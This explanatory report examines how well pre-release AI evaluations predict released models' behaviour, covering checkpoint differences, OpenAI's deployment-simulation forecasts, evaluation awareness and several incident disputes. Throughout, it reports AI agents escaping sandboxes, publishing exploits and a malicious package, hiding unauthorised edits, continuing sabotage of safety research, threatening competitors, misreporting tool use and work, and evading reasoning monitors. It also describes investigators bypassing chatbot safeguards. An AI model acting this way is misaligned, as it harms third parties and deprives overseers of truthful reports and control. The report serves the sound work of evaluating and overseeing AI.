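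METR also tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at at least 16 hours, beyond the reliable range of METR's task suite. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person that long, so the suite could not have reliably shown whether the April version could handle much longer tasks. METR lists the model as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)". Consistent use of such labels would have prevented some of the confusion over GPT-5.5.

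### Warnings about early behaviour

Behaviour can change more than capability between an early checkpoint and release, because developers often train specifically against the problems they find. In 2025, for example, Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic published the warning in the model's system card that May. It attributed the behaviour mainly to the snapshot's willingness to follow harmful system prompts, and said it had largely fixed this in the final model.

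Apollo's warning was useful to Anthropic, but it was based on an earlier version of the model than the one customers received. Anthropic itself provided the reassurance about the final model. A stronger check would have the same outside evaluator run the same test on both versions.

An outside tester gave two unreleased checkpoints of Mythos Preview transcripts in which an AI agent had already begun to sabotage safety research, and measured how often each checkpoint continued the sabotage. According to Anthropic, the earlier checkpoint did so in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, still more than twice the 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Since Anthropic released neither checkpoint, the 7% is not a figure for the version its partners received. It is also weak evidence about ordinary use, where a model would have to start the sabotage itself. The tester did not find Mythos Preview sabotaging the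 research unprompted at either checkpoint.

The worst incidents Anthropic saw with Mythos Preview all involved earlier versions. One version was told to escape from a secured test computer and message a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked. Another edited files it had no permission to edit and kept the changes out of the project's history. Anthropic adjusted the training several times with such behaviour in mind, and it has not seen equally severe cases in the final model.

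For the rarest behaviours, however, an absence of cases is weak evidence of change. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by earlier versions in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. At a rate of one in a million, the chance of finding none in *N* transcripts is about

*e*^(−*N* / 1,000,000)

Even with reliable detection, monitors would need to find no cases in about 3 million transcripts from the final version to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in a million. Targeted tests can provide evidence sooner. In a simulated production system that tempted models to take destructive shortcuts, the final version took them 0.3% of the time, less often than the early version or any older Claude model in the comparison. Anthropic's broader behavioural audit found no cases in which the final version took a destructive action without fully disclosing it.

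An early snapshot can also pass a test and misbehave later without any further training. Before allowing widespread internal use from 24 February, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing the first deployable version for signs of misalignment. It found no coherent harmful goals and approved the model. The most concerning behaviour emerged only during monitored internal use. Anthropic thinks the review did not test the model hard enough in long sessions, where rare problems were more likely to appear.

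### Which snapshots Anthropic tests

In its 2026 system cards for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that results come from the final snapshot, with safeguards, unless it specifies otherwise. The Mythos Preview card contains many exceptions.

| Test | Version of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own hacking benchmarks | Final |
| Main automated audit of behaviour | Final |
| Automated biology and chemistry tests | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version |
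| Expert red-teaming and human trials in biology | Helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot |
| Outside tests on cyber ranges | Early snapshot |
| Outside test of AI research skill | Early snapshot |
| Comparison with other developers' models on Petri, an open-source behavioural audit | Significantly earlier version |
| Andon Labs' business simulation | Earlier version |
| Outside test of sabotaging safety research | Two unreleased checkpoints |
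| Destructive actions in a simulated production system | Early and final |

Automated tests are quick to repeat, so Anthropic can run them on the final weights. Tests that need people or outside organisations take longer, and many are run on older versions. This is unfortunate, because an expert working with the model for days may notice things that a multiple-choice test cannot reveal.

Anthropic used an older snapshot for the human trials in biology because automated scores gave it confidence that the snapshot's relevant capabilities were comparable to the released model's. Comparing scores is sensible, and much better than assuming that nothing changed, but it is limited by the same saturation that hid the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If both snapshots score near the maximum on the automated tests, one could still be considerably more useful to a person planning an experiment.

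For each automated biology and chemistry test, Anthropic reports the highest score among the snapshots and the helpful-only version, so the reported score may come from a version that no customer can use.

Andon Labs, a company that runs simulated businesses with AI agents, tested the behaviour of an earlier Mythos version by having it compete against Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 at running vending machines. Andon warned in the system prompt that only the most profitable agent would survive. The Mythos version was much more aggressive than its rivals. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. Anthropic regretted that it could not give Andon the final model. It expected that model to behave at least modestly better because it had done somewhat better on related internal tests, but those tests generally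 did not combine long runs with several competing agents. Andon's result was therefore still more direct evidence about this kind of behaviour than Anthropic's forecast, even though it came from an earlier version.

The approach was much the same in July 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5. The company evaluates multiple snapshots during training and bases its final risk determination on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The trend is useful because a sudden jump between neighbouring snapshots may indicate a faulty test, and a steady rise gives some idea of what a few more weeks of training could add. Anthropic may skip slower work, such as human trials, for models that do not advance the frontier.

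### What later training changes

Training after an early checkpoint usually aims to make a model more capable, and the Mythos results fit that expectation. Further training may not improve every skill, as Sol's biology scores dropped slightly after its August update. Even so, a later version is more likely to pass a test that the early checkpoint failed than to fail one that it passed.

The effect on behaviour is less uniform. Anthropic took transcripts in which a trained model had misbehaved, cut each off just before the bad action, and had two versions of Mythos Preview continue from there. One was the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and the other was the final model, after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user asked increased most with that further training, while deception and destructive actions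 decreased modestly.

This experiment covers much more training than takes place between two late checkpoints. It may also exaggerate the increases, because all the transcripts came from trained models that had already misbehaved. Anthropic adds that a base model's natural behaviour as a coding agent is hard to define. Still, a plausible cause of the mixed result is that training that rewards finished tasks can also reward shortcuts, while developers train directly against the deception and damage they notice. In some cases Anthropic traced the changes to training data that had reinforced closely related behaviour.

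The rate of misbehaviour measured in an early version is therefore a poor estimate of the released model's rate, even when the test is sound. Later training probably lowers the rate if the developer has seen the problem and worked on it. Misbehaviour that nobody noticed, or that helped the model score well in training, may persist or become more common.

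## Forecasts and test behaviour compared with real use

Stress tests are a poor guide to how often users will see a model misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that GPT-5.1 produced disallowed hateful content on 15.9% of OpenAI's challenging prompts in that category, but in 0.038% of its replies to real users. OpenAI chose the prompts because earlier models had handled them badly, so a large gap is unsurprising.

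To estimate how often an unreleased model will misbehave in everyday use, OpenAI now also gives it recent conversations that people had with its predecessor. After release, OpenAI can count the same kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic and check the estimate.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI calls the method Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and deletes everything that came after them.
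2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI is not yet tracking.
4. OpenAI fixes a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and another model uses it to label the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI applies the same grading prompts to real replies and compares the two rates.

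Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 for two train fares and then asked it to add them up. OpenAI keeps both requests and the first answer, removes the second answer, and has GPT-5.4 write a new one. GPT-5.4 is therefore responding to a real user's conversation, including what the older model said earlier.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to false claims of having finished a task. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts, the API, Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

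### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI measures accuracy by *multiplicative error*, the factor by which a forecast is too high or too low. For a forecast rate *f* and a real rate *r*, the error is

*E* = max(*f*/*r*, *r*/*f*)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5, where a perfect forecast has an error of 1. About half the forecasts were further off than the median. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5.

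The table shows seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast | Error if no change assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
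| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, which nobody could have guessed from GPT-5.2's rate. It was wrong about *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI expected this to become rarer, but it became three times as common.

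The simulation beat the no-change assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours. It did slightly worse than that assumption on the overall score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. That score gives most weight to common behaviours, so fabricated facts, calculator hacking and lying about tools largely determined the result. The simulation beat the no-change assumption on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Some of this difference is to be expected, because assuming no change works well when little changes.

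In OpenAI's most quoted result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). These cases, drawn from nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, are those where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where the models had produced no violations on the prompts, so the scores showed no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

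At release, a developer doesn't yet know which rates will change, so it can't look only at the large changes. The figure of 20 out of 27 is therefore closer to what OpenAI could expect when deciding whether to release a model. That result is still useful, and the simulation doesn't need a separate set of prompts for each behaviour.

Williams and colleagues made their predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. They registered predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the real rates. The March predictions also beat the no-change assumption on 11 of 20 behaviours, but their overall score was no better.

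### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own deployment. If *f* is the forecast from the old conversations, *g* the rate when the model replays its own, and *r* the real rate, then

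*f*/*r* = (*f*/*g*) × (*g*/*r*)

The first ratio reflects the change in conversations, and the second reflects the flaws in the simulation. With invented rates of *f* = 12, *g* = 15 and *r* = 30, the forecast is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the real rate. It is too low by a factor of 2.5, made up of a factor of 1.25 from the change in conversations and a factor of 2 from the simulation.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. A perfect simulation would have reduced the worst error from 21 to about 2.5. Although the test used real users' words, it generated replies through different software from that used to serve customers. Williams and colleagues suspect that this difference, another case of the harness problem, was the main cause. OpenAI has since corrected it.

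The real rate also changes over time. For a typical behaviour, it varied more from week to week under the same model than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. A forecast that was right for the second week after release could be noticeably wrong by the tenth.

The audit in step 3 is harder to assess because OpenAI knows of only one new kind of misalignment in this traffic, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. According to a later reconstruction, the audit would have found it before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rarer kind of misalignment.

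### Whether models recognise the simulation

If a model behaves differently under test, any forecast of its behaviour in real use could be wrong. Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in about half of GPT-5.5's samples from Apollo's sandbagging test. Williams and colleagues checked for such awareness in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and used monitors to search the original model's reasoning for signs of awareness.

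| Conversations | Copy labels it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The copy recognised ordinary tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations lack these cues because they come from real users. This removes one reason for a model to behave unnaturally, but forecasts based on replayed conversations can still be inaccurate. The forecast for calculator hacking, which was off by a factor of 21, was based on such conversations.

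### Agents with simulated tools

Replaying a chat is fairly simple because the candidate model only has to write text. A coding agent may delete files or send data over a network, and letting an unreleased model do that on live systems could cause the harm OpenAI wants to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate the response to each tool call.

This simulator can consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses, and it has read-only access to network services. It can run commands in the copied code and report what happens. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using GPT-5.5 as the candidate. They showed a judge model a real and a simulated ending and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra resources and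 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Newer models have been harder to simulate. The judge chose the simulated ending 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, though the judge was also a newer model and may have been better at spotting simulated endings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of 54,218 simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. So the close match OpenAI found with GPT-5.2 in chat did not hold for Astra in coding.

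In the simulation, 34 of Astra's runs contained behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 of Sol's. The difference is too large to be chance, and it persisted when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model voiced awareness of being tested. But the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' reasoning does. Some of the drop could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Astra probably does overreach less than Sol, since it also did so in several other tests, but whether it does so only half as often is less certain.

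### The forecasts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI used the method for Sol's release in July 2026. It replayed conversations from GPT-5.5 and forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break its harassment policy. It expected about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad replies about mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also expected about 30% fewer false claims of completed work.

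These changes come from comparing one simulation with another. OpenAI replayed the same kind of conversations with both Sol and GPT-5.5, so any flaw affecting both models equally would cancel out. If the simulation halves every rate, the ratio between the two models stays correct. The comparison fails if a flaw affects only one of them, as it might if Sol used a badly simulated tool more often.

Some of the predicted changes may also be noise. OpenAI treated a difference as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and did not correct for testing many categories. At that threshold, up to about one in ten categories with no real change would appear to have changed.

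OpenAI also published a forecast for GPT-5.5 but could not fairly check it, because it had since changed the simulation so much that its new measurements of GPT-5.5's traffic were not comparable with the old estimates. It did replay GPT-5.5 in that model's own conversations, with median errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests how realistic the simulation is, but leaves out the error that arises when people bring new requests to a new model. OpenAI said it would make proper checks a priority for future releases. Until it does, readers of a system card have to judge the current forecasts mainly by how accurate older ones were.

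OpenAI partly checked the simulation's forecast for coding agents. The simulation had suggested that Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of Sol. However, some of the replayed sessions came from a near-final version of Sol, which made the prediction easier than one based entirely on an older model's traffic.

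### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers can't see ChatGPT's traffic. The nearest public equivalent is WildChat, a set of conversations that researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

Forecasts based on WildChat had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI traffic. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of 2.44 would mean a forecast of about 24 or about 4 in 100,000. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to find out roughly which problems are common, but would often be wrong about whether a new model had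 improved.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's raw reasoning either. When the grader had no access to it, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so it may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies'. Nobody has shown that old chats can predict the behaviour of coding agents. An outsider could make a forecast from a good public dataset but would still need the developer's traffic to check it.

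### What replayed conversations leave out

The clearest gap between tests and real use is in rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect its current simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million would miss it about 90% of the time, but the released model would fail this way about 100 times over a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the bias this introduces, but that works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky.

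The method also covers new uses poorly, because every replayed conversation began with an older model. If a release adds a tool or makes the model good at something it used to fail at, people will start asking for things that rarely appear in the old conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that its good results across the GPT-5 series don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

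The simulation also stops after one reply, whereas a real user can respond, and someone trying to get round a refusal will try again with different wording. Simulating more turns made no meaningful difference in OpenAI's preliminary experiments. That is some reassurance about ordinary chats but little evidence about determined attackers, who change their methods in response to each new model's defences. OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and adversarial tests for those cases.

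### Tests that reached the real internet

In 2026, several AI agents under test acted on real computer systems while describing them in their reasoning as part of an exercise. Because each of these accidents was both a test and a real event, evaluators had a rare chance to see how test behaviour and real behaviour are connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, found in transcripts its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. An outside partner had built all the exercises, in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

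In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of these systems leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database. In its reasoning throughout the run, Mythos 5 mostly described the internet as simulated.

Anthropic then reran the model from saved points in the transcript, changing what it saw. When signs of a real system were added just before the model committed to the upload, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. With or without these signs, it went on acting outside its assigned systems in about 45% of runs. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked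 for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly made that judgement about 1% of the time in its reasoning during the original run. A short test of whether the model can recognise a real system would therefore have given a reassuring result that did not hold in a long run.

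Part of the explanation seems to be that the model tends to continue what it is already doing. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. This tendency also limits what the replays can show, since they began with transcripts in which the model was already on its way to doing harm.

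Other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. Signs that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but a banner forbidding access cut the share of runs in which it touched the system from about 69% to 23%. An internal research model broke into a third party's system and stopped once it recognised a real company's name. This restraint was not typical of the model, which backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs when Anthropic replayed the moment.

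Here the model behaved worse when it believed, or at least claimed, that everything was simulated. Evaluators usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a test overstate or understate harm, and the tester may not know which has happened.

The same problem affects Anthropic's follow-up, a simulated version of the exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was fake, which this time was true. The auditing model that ran the exercise was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models are probably better behaved, but the 31% and 33% aren't estimates of how often they would do this on the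 real internet.

The incidents also do not show what customers should expect, because the models had been told to hack something and were running without the released products' safeguards. Anthropic found that its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are stronger evidence about its pre-release audits, which gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe and had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

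### AISI's incident and a simulated follow-up

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had a similar incident in its own testing, but with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned attacks on real people and organisations, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one attack, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and then used a false identity to vouch for it.

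The developer Simon Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising, given that AISI had also turned off the companies' cyber classifiers. The lack of classifiers explains why nothing stopped the attacks, but not why the models chose targets that had nothing to do with the exercise. A customer with looser safeguards would want to know why the models chose those targets.

AISI also built a simulated hacking exercise based on recent attacks of this kind and tested GPT-6 Astra in it. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. To forecast real behaviour, one would need to know how often customers leave such limits unstated. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and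 AISI did not yet know how much this had influenced the model's actions.

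## Disputes over whether a result represents the product

Willison accepted that the attacks had happened, but he thought AISI's set-up explained them because it lacked classifiers. Developers often raise this kind of objection to unwelcome results, and critics raise similar ones to results that are favourable to a product. The objections fall into five types, and a further test or a better record of the original test could in principle settle each of them.

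| Objection | What the objector claims | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong version | Customers have different weights | The same test on both versions |
| Wrong harness or budget | Customers' software or spending limits would give a different score | A rerun in the product's harness at a realistic budget |
| Different safeguards | The test left out protections that customers encounter, or included some that they don't | A rerun through the product |
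| Unrealistic effort | Real users would not try so hard, or real attackers would try harder | A record of the testers' hours and skill, compared with those of likely users |
| Outdated result | The developer has since changed the product | A rerun on the current product |

A single dispute can be of several types at once. Whether anyone can settle it depends mostly on who has access to the model, the product or the transcripts.

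### OpenAI's checkpoints

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a new reasoning model. The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, adds that a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that OpenAI was still developing. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also defended its use of "near final" models and automated tests, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

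Outsiders could not check either statement without access to both versions. The later confusion over Mythos Preview's versions shows why the difference can matter. For a model close to a threshold, a developer would need to publish both versions' scores rather than only describe them as "nearly identical".

The same Financial Times report also contained a complaint that OpenAI was doing too little testing. The company had committed to testing whether customised versions of its models could help with misuse such as the creation of biological weapons. This testing requires special datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts, and according to the newspaper, OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o but gave no results for fine-tuned versions of newer models. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems,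 said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Readers could check whether the safety report contained fine-tuning results, but not whether the missing tests would have changed OpenAI's conclusions. The complaint also went in the opposite direction from most developers' objections. The former employee's point was about the wrong version, but the missing fine-tuning meant that the tests might have been too weak whichever version OpenAI used.

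### Meta's leaderboard entry

In the same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's announcement cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score, which ranked second on the leaderboard, came from a version tuned for conversation that differed from the one Meta released. The announcement did call it an experimental chat version, but a reader could easily have missed the distinction.

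People who downloaded the public model noticed that it behaved differently from the entry, which wrote long replies full of emojis. LMArena's organisers said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. They published more than 2,000 of the entry's head-to-head comparisons, changed their rules and added the public model, which ranked 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants.

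This dispute had little to do with safety, but it is a rare case in which outsiders could settle an objection within days, because the weights were public and voters could judge both versions on the same leaderboard site. The two versions probably ranked so far apart because Meta had tuned the experimental one for the quality that LMArena measures. They might have scored much closer together on a mathematics test, so the case doesn't show how much a developer's versions usually differ.

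### Two scores for o3

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported that the model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had built with funding from OpenAI. No other model had solved more than 2% at the time. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released model and found that it solved about 10%.

Some readers took the gap as a sign that OpenAI had misled the public. Epoch AI offered more ordinary explanations. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or allowed more computation. It might also have used different problems, since its figure came from a set of 180 and Epoch AI's from a later set of 290.

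The choice of problems cannot explain the whole gap if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solutions. Even if the model had failed every one of the 110 extra problems, it would have scored

45 / 290 ≈ 16%

which is still well above 10%. At least part of the difference must then have come from the model, the harness, the budget or chance.

There is evidence for both explanations, the computing budget and the model version. OpenAI said in December that it had reached 25% with aggressive computation settings, and its chart also showed a lower figure close to the one Epoch AI later found. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, had also tested the December model. It said that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released setting used less computation.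 The December model had scored 75.7% on those puzzles with the smaller of its two budgets, while the released one scored 53% at its medium setting. Around the time of the release, Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, also said that the company had optimised the production model for speed and everyday use, and that its benchmark results might differ from December's.

Epoch AI could measure the product, but nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the December model. Several factors changed at once and may interact, so no outsider could determine how much each contributed to the 15-point gap. A customer in April 2025 needed the 10% figure. The 25% figure was useful to someone asking what OpenAI's methods could achieve at greater expense, provided they knew about the expense.

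### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

Disputes about Chinese models are more complicated because people use the same model in very different ways. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. It downloaded DeepSeek's public weights and ran them on its own servers, so it did not test DeepSeek's app or programming interface.

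DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, while the American reference models complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their working material. The American models did better on most capability tests, especially in software engineering and hacking.

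Eric Hartford, who develops open models, objected that CAISI had presented ordinary weaknesses as a national security threat. He also thought CAISI had not clearly distinguished running DeepSeek's weights on one's own computer from sending data to DeepSeek's service. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI, which gave critics some reason to suspect a political purpose. DeepSeek appears to have published no reply on whether CAISI's set-up represented its service.

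CAISI's set-up represents a company that downloads the weights and adds no protection beyond the model's own refusals. Its results are weaker evidence about DeepSeek's app, which may have filters outside the model. If a hypothetical filter stopped nine in ten of the answers that R1-0528 gave under the jailbreak, the app would answer about 9% of the malicious requests, almost the same as the American figure. Anyone could look for a real filter by sending the same requests through the app.

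A related objection to the comparison between countries is that developers serve most leading American models only through their own systems, so a tester may encounter safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. CAISI's American group included OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are public, like DeepSeek's. Comparing DeepSeek with gpt-oss is therefore fairer to DeepSeek than comparing it with the group average, but it addresses a narrower question, because many customers choose between a service with safeguards and a downloaded model without them.

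CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. Whether the test uses the weights or Moonshot's own service matters less for this ranking than it would for a jailbreak rate, because filters mainly affect harmful requests. The harness and budget matter more, and an outside researcher could vary both using the public weights. Moonshot also appears not to have said publicly whether the test represented its product.

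Open weights make CAISI's results easier to check than those of most government tests. Outsiders can repeat the public benchmarks on the same weights years later, even after the developer has changed its service. They can't fully repeat tests that use CAISI's private tasks, such as its internal version of CVE-Bench.

### GAO's covert tests of live chatbots

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the public uses them. According to its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), GAO chose the four most-used platforms. It randomly assigned two to receive requests about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to receive requests about an attack on the electrical grid.

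*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, describes the procedure in more detail. Investigators opened individual accounts under false identities, posing as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from NIST, MITRE (a nonprofit research organisation) and academic studies. These prompts failed on all four platforms, and the investigators then improvised, adapting their requests to each platform's answers. A test ended when the platform had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it had not.

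All four platforms produced such information in under 12 hours. GAO called the information viable, meaning that a person could probably carry out the plan, though the attack might still fail. Investigators consulted specialists, including a bomb squad commander, and visited suggested locations, but safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step. They also found mistakes. One plan had roads in the wrong place, and in another case high walls would have made the targets hard to see, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

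Every platform's safeguards at some point refused a request, removed content or suspended an account, but GAO bypassed them each time with common techniques. One company suspended the covert account only after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after, but Brinsa notes that GAO could not tell whether these deletions were safeguards or errors.

The failure of the prewritten prompts may be the most useful result for anyone relying on pre-release tests. All four products resisted a fixed list of prompts, but a person who adjusted the requests got past their safeguards within hours. Such a list is easy to rerun and good for comparing versions, but it can greatly overstate how well a safeguard withstands someone who keeps trying.

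### The companies' replies to GAO

Google responded that GAO had tested earlier models. This was correct, since GAO ran its tests around April, about seven months before the report became public on 18 November. In that time, OpenAI released Sol and changed the version in ChatGPT. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that all four companies also told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

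Those changes may well have closed the routes GAO used. They may also have left others open, and a more capable model could write a better plan once someone got past its safeguards. Only a rerun on the current products could show the combined effect. Investigators would need to improvise again, because repeating the exact messages from the spring would test little more than whether the companies had fixed their products' responses to them.

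Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Mascaro reports that the company took the finding seriously but said it could not verify it. According to ABC News, GAO redacted specific results and model details to prevent misuse and shared its findings with the companies on request. A company would need the actual conversation to find out which safeguard failed, but it cannot safely publish that conversation to prove its point. Readers therefore have to trust either GAO's assessment or the company's.

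Twelve hours is a long time for an ordinary user who stumbles on a dangerous topic, but very little for someone planning a mass killing, so the word "determined" does not necessarily mean that GAO's effort was unrealistic. The investigators used common techniques and consumer accounts, later paying for higher usage limits on Claude, Gemini and Grok. Their experience may still have helped, and GAO cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user. The test would be badly unrepresentative as a measure of how often ordinary people get such answers. It is more likely to understate the risk from a patient attacker, who can work for longer than 12 hours and try more platforms.

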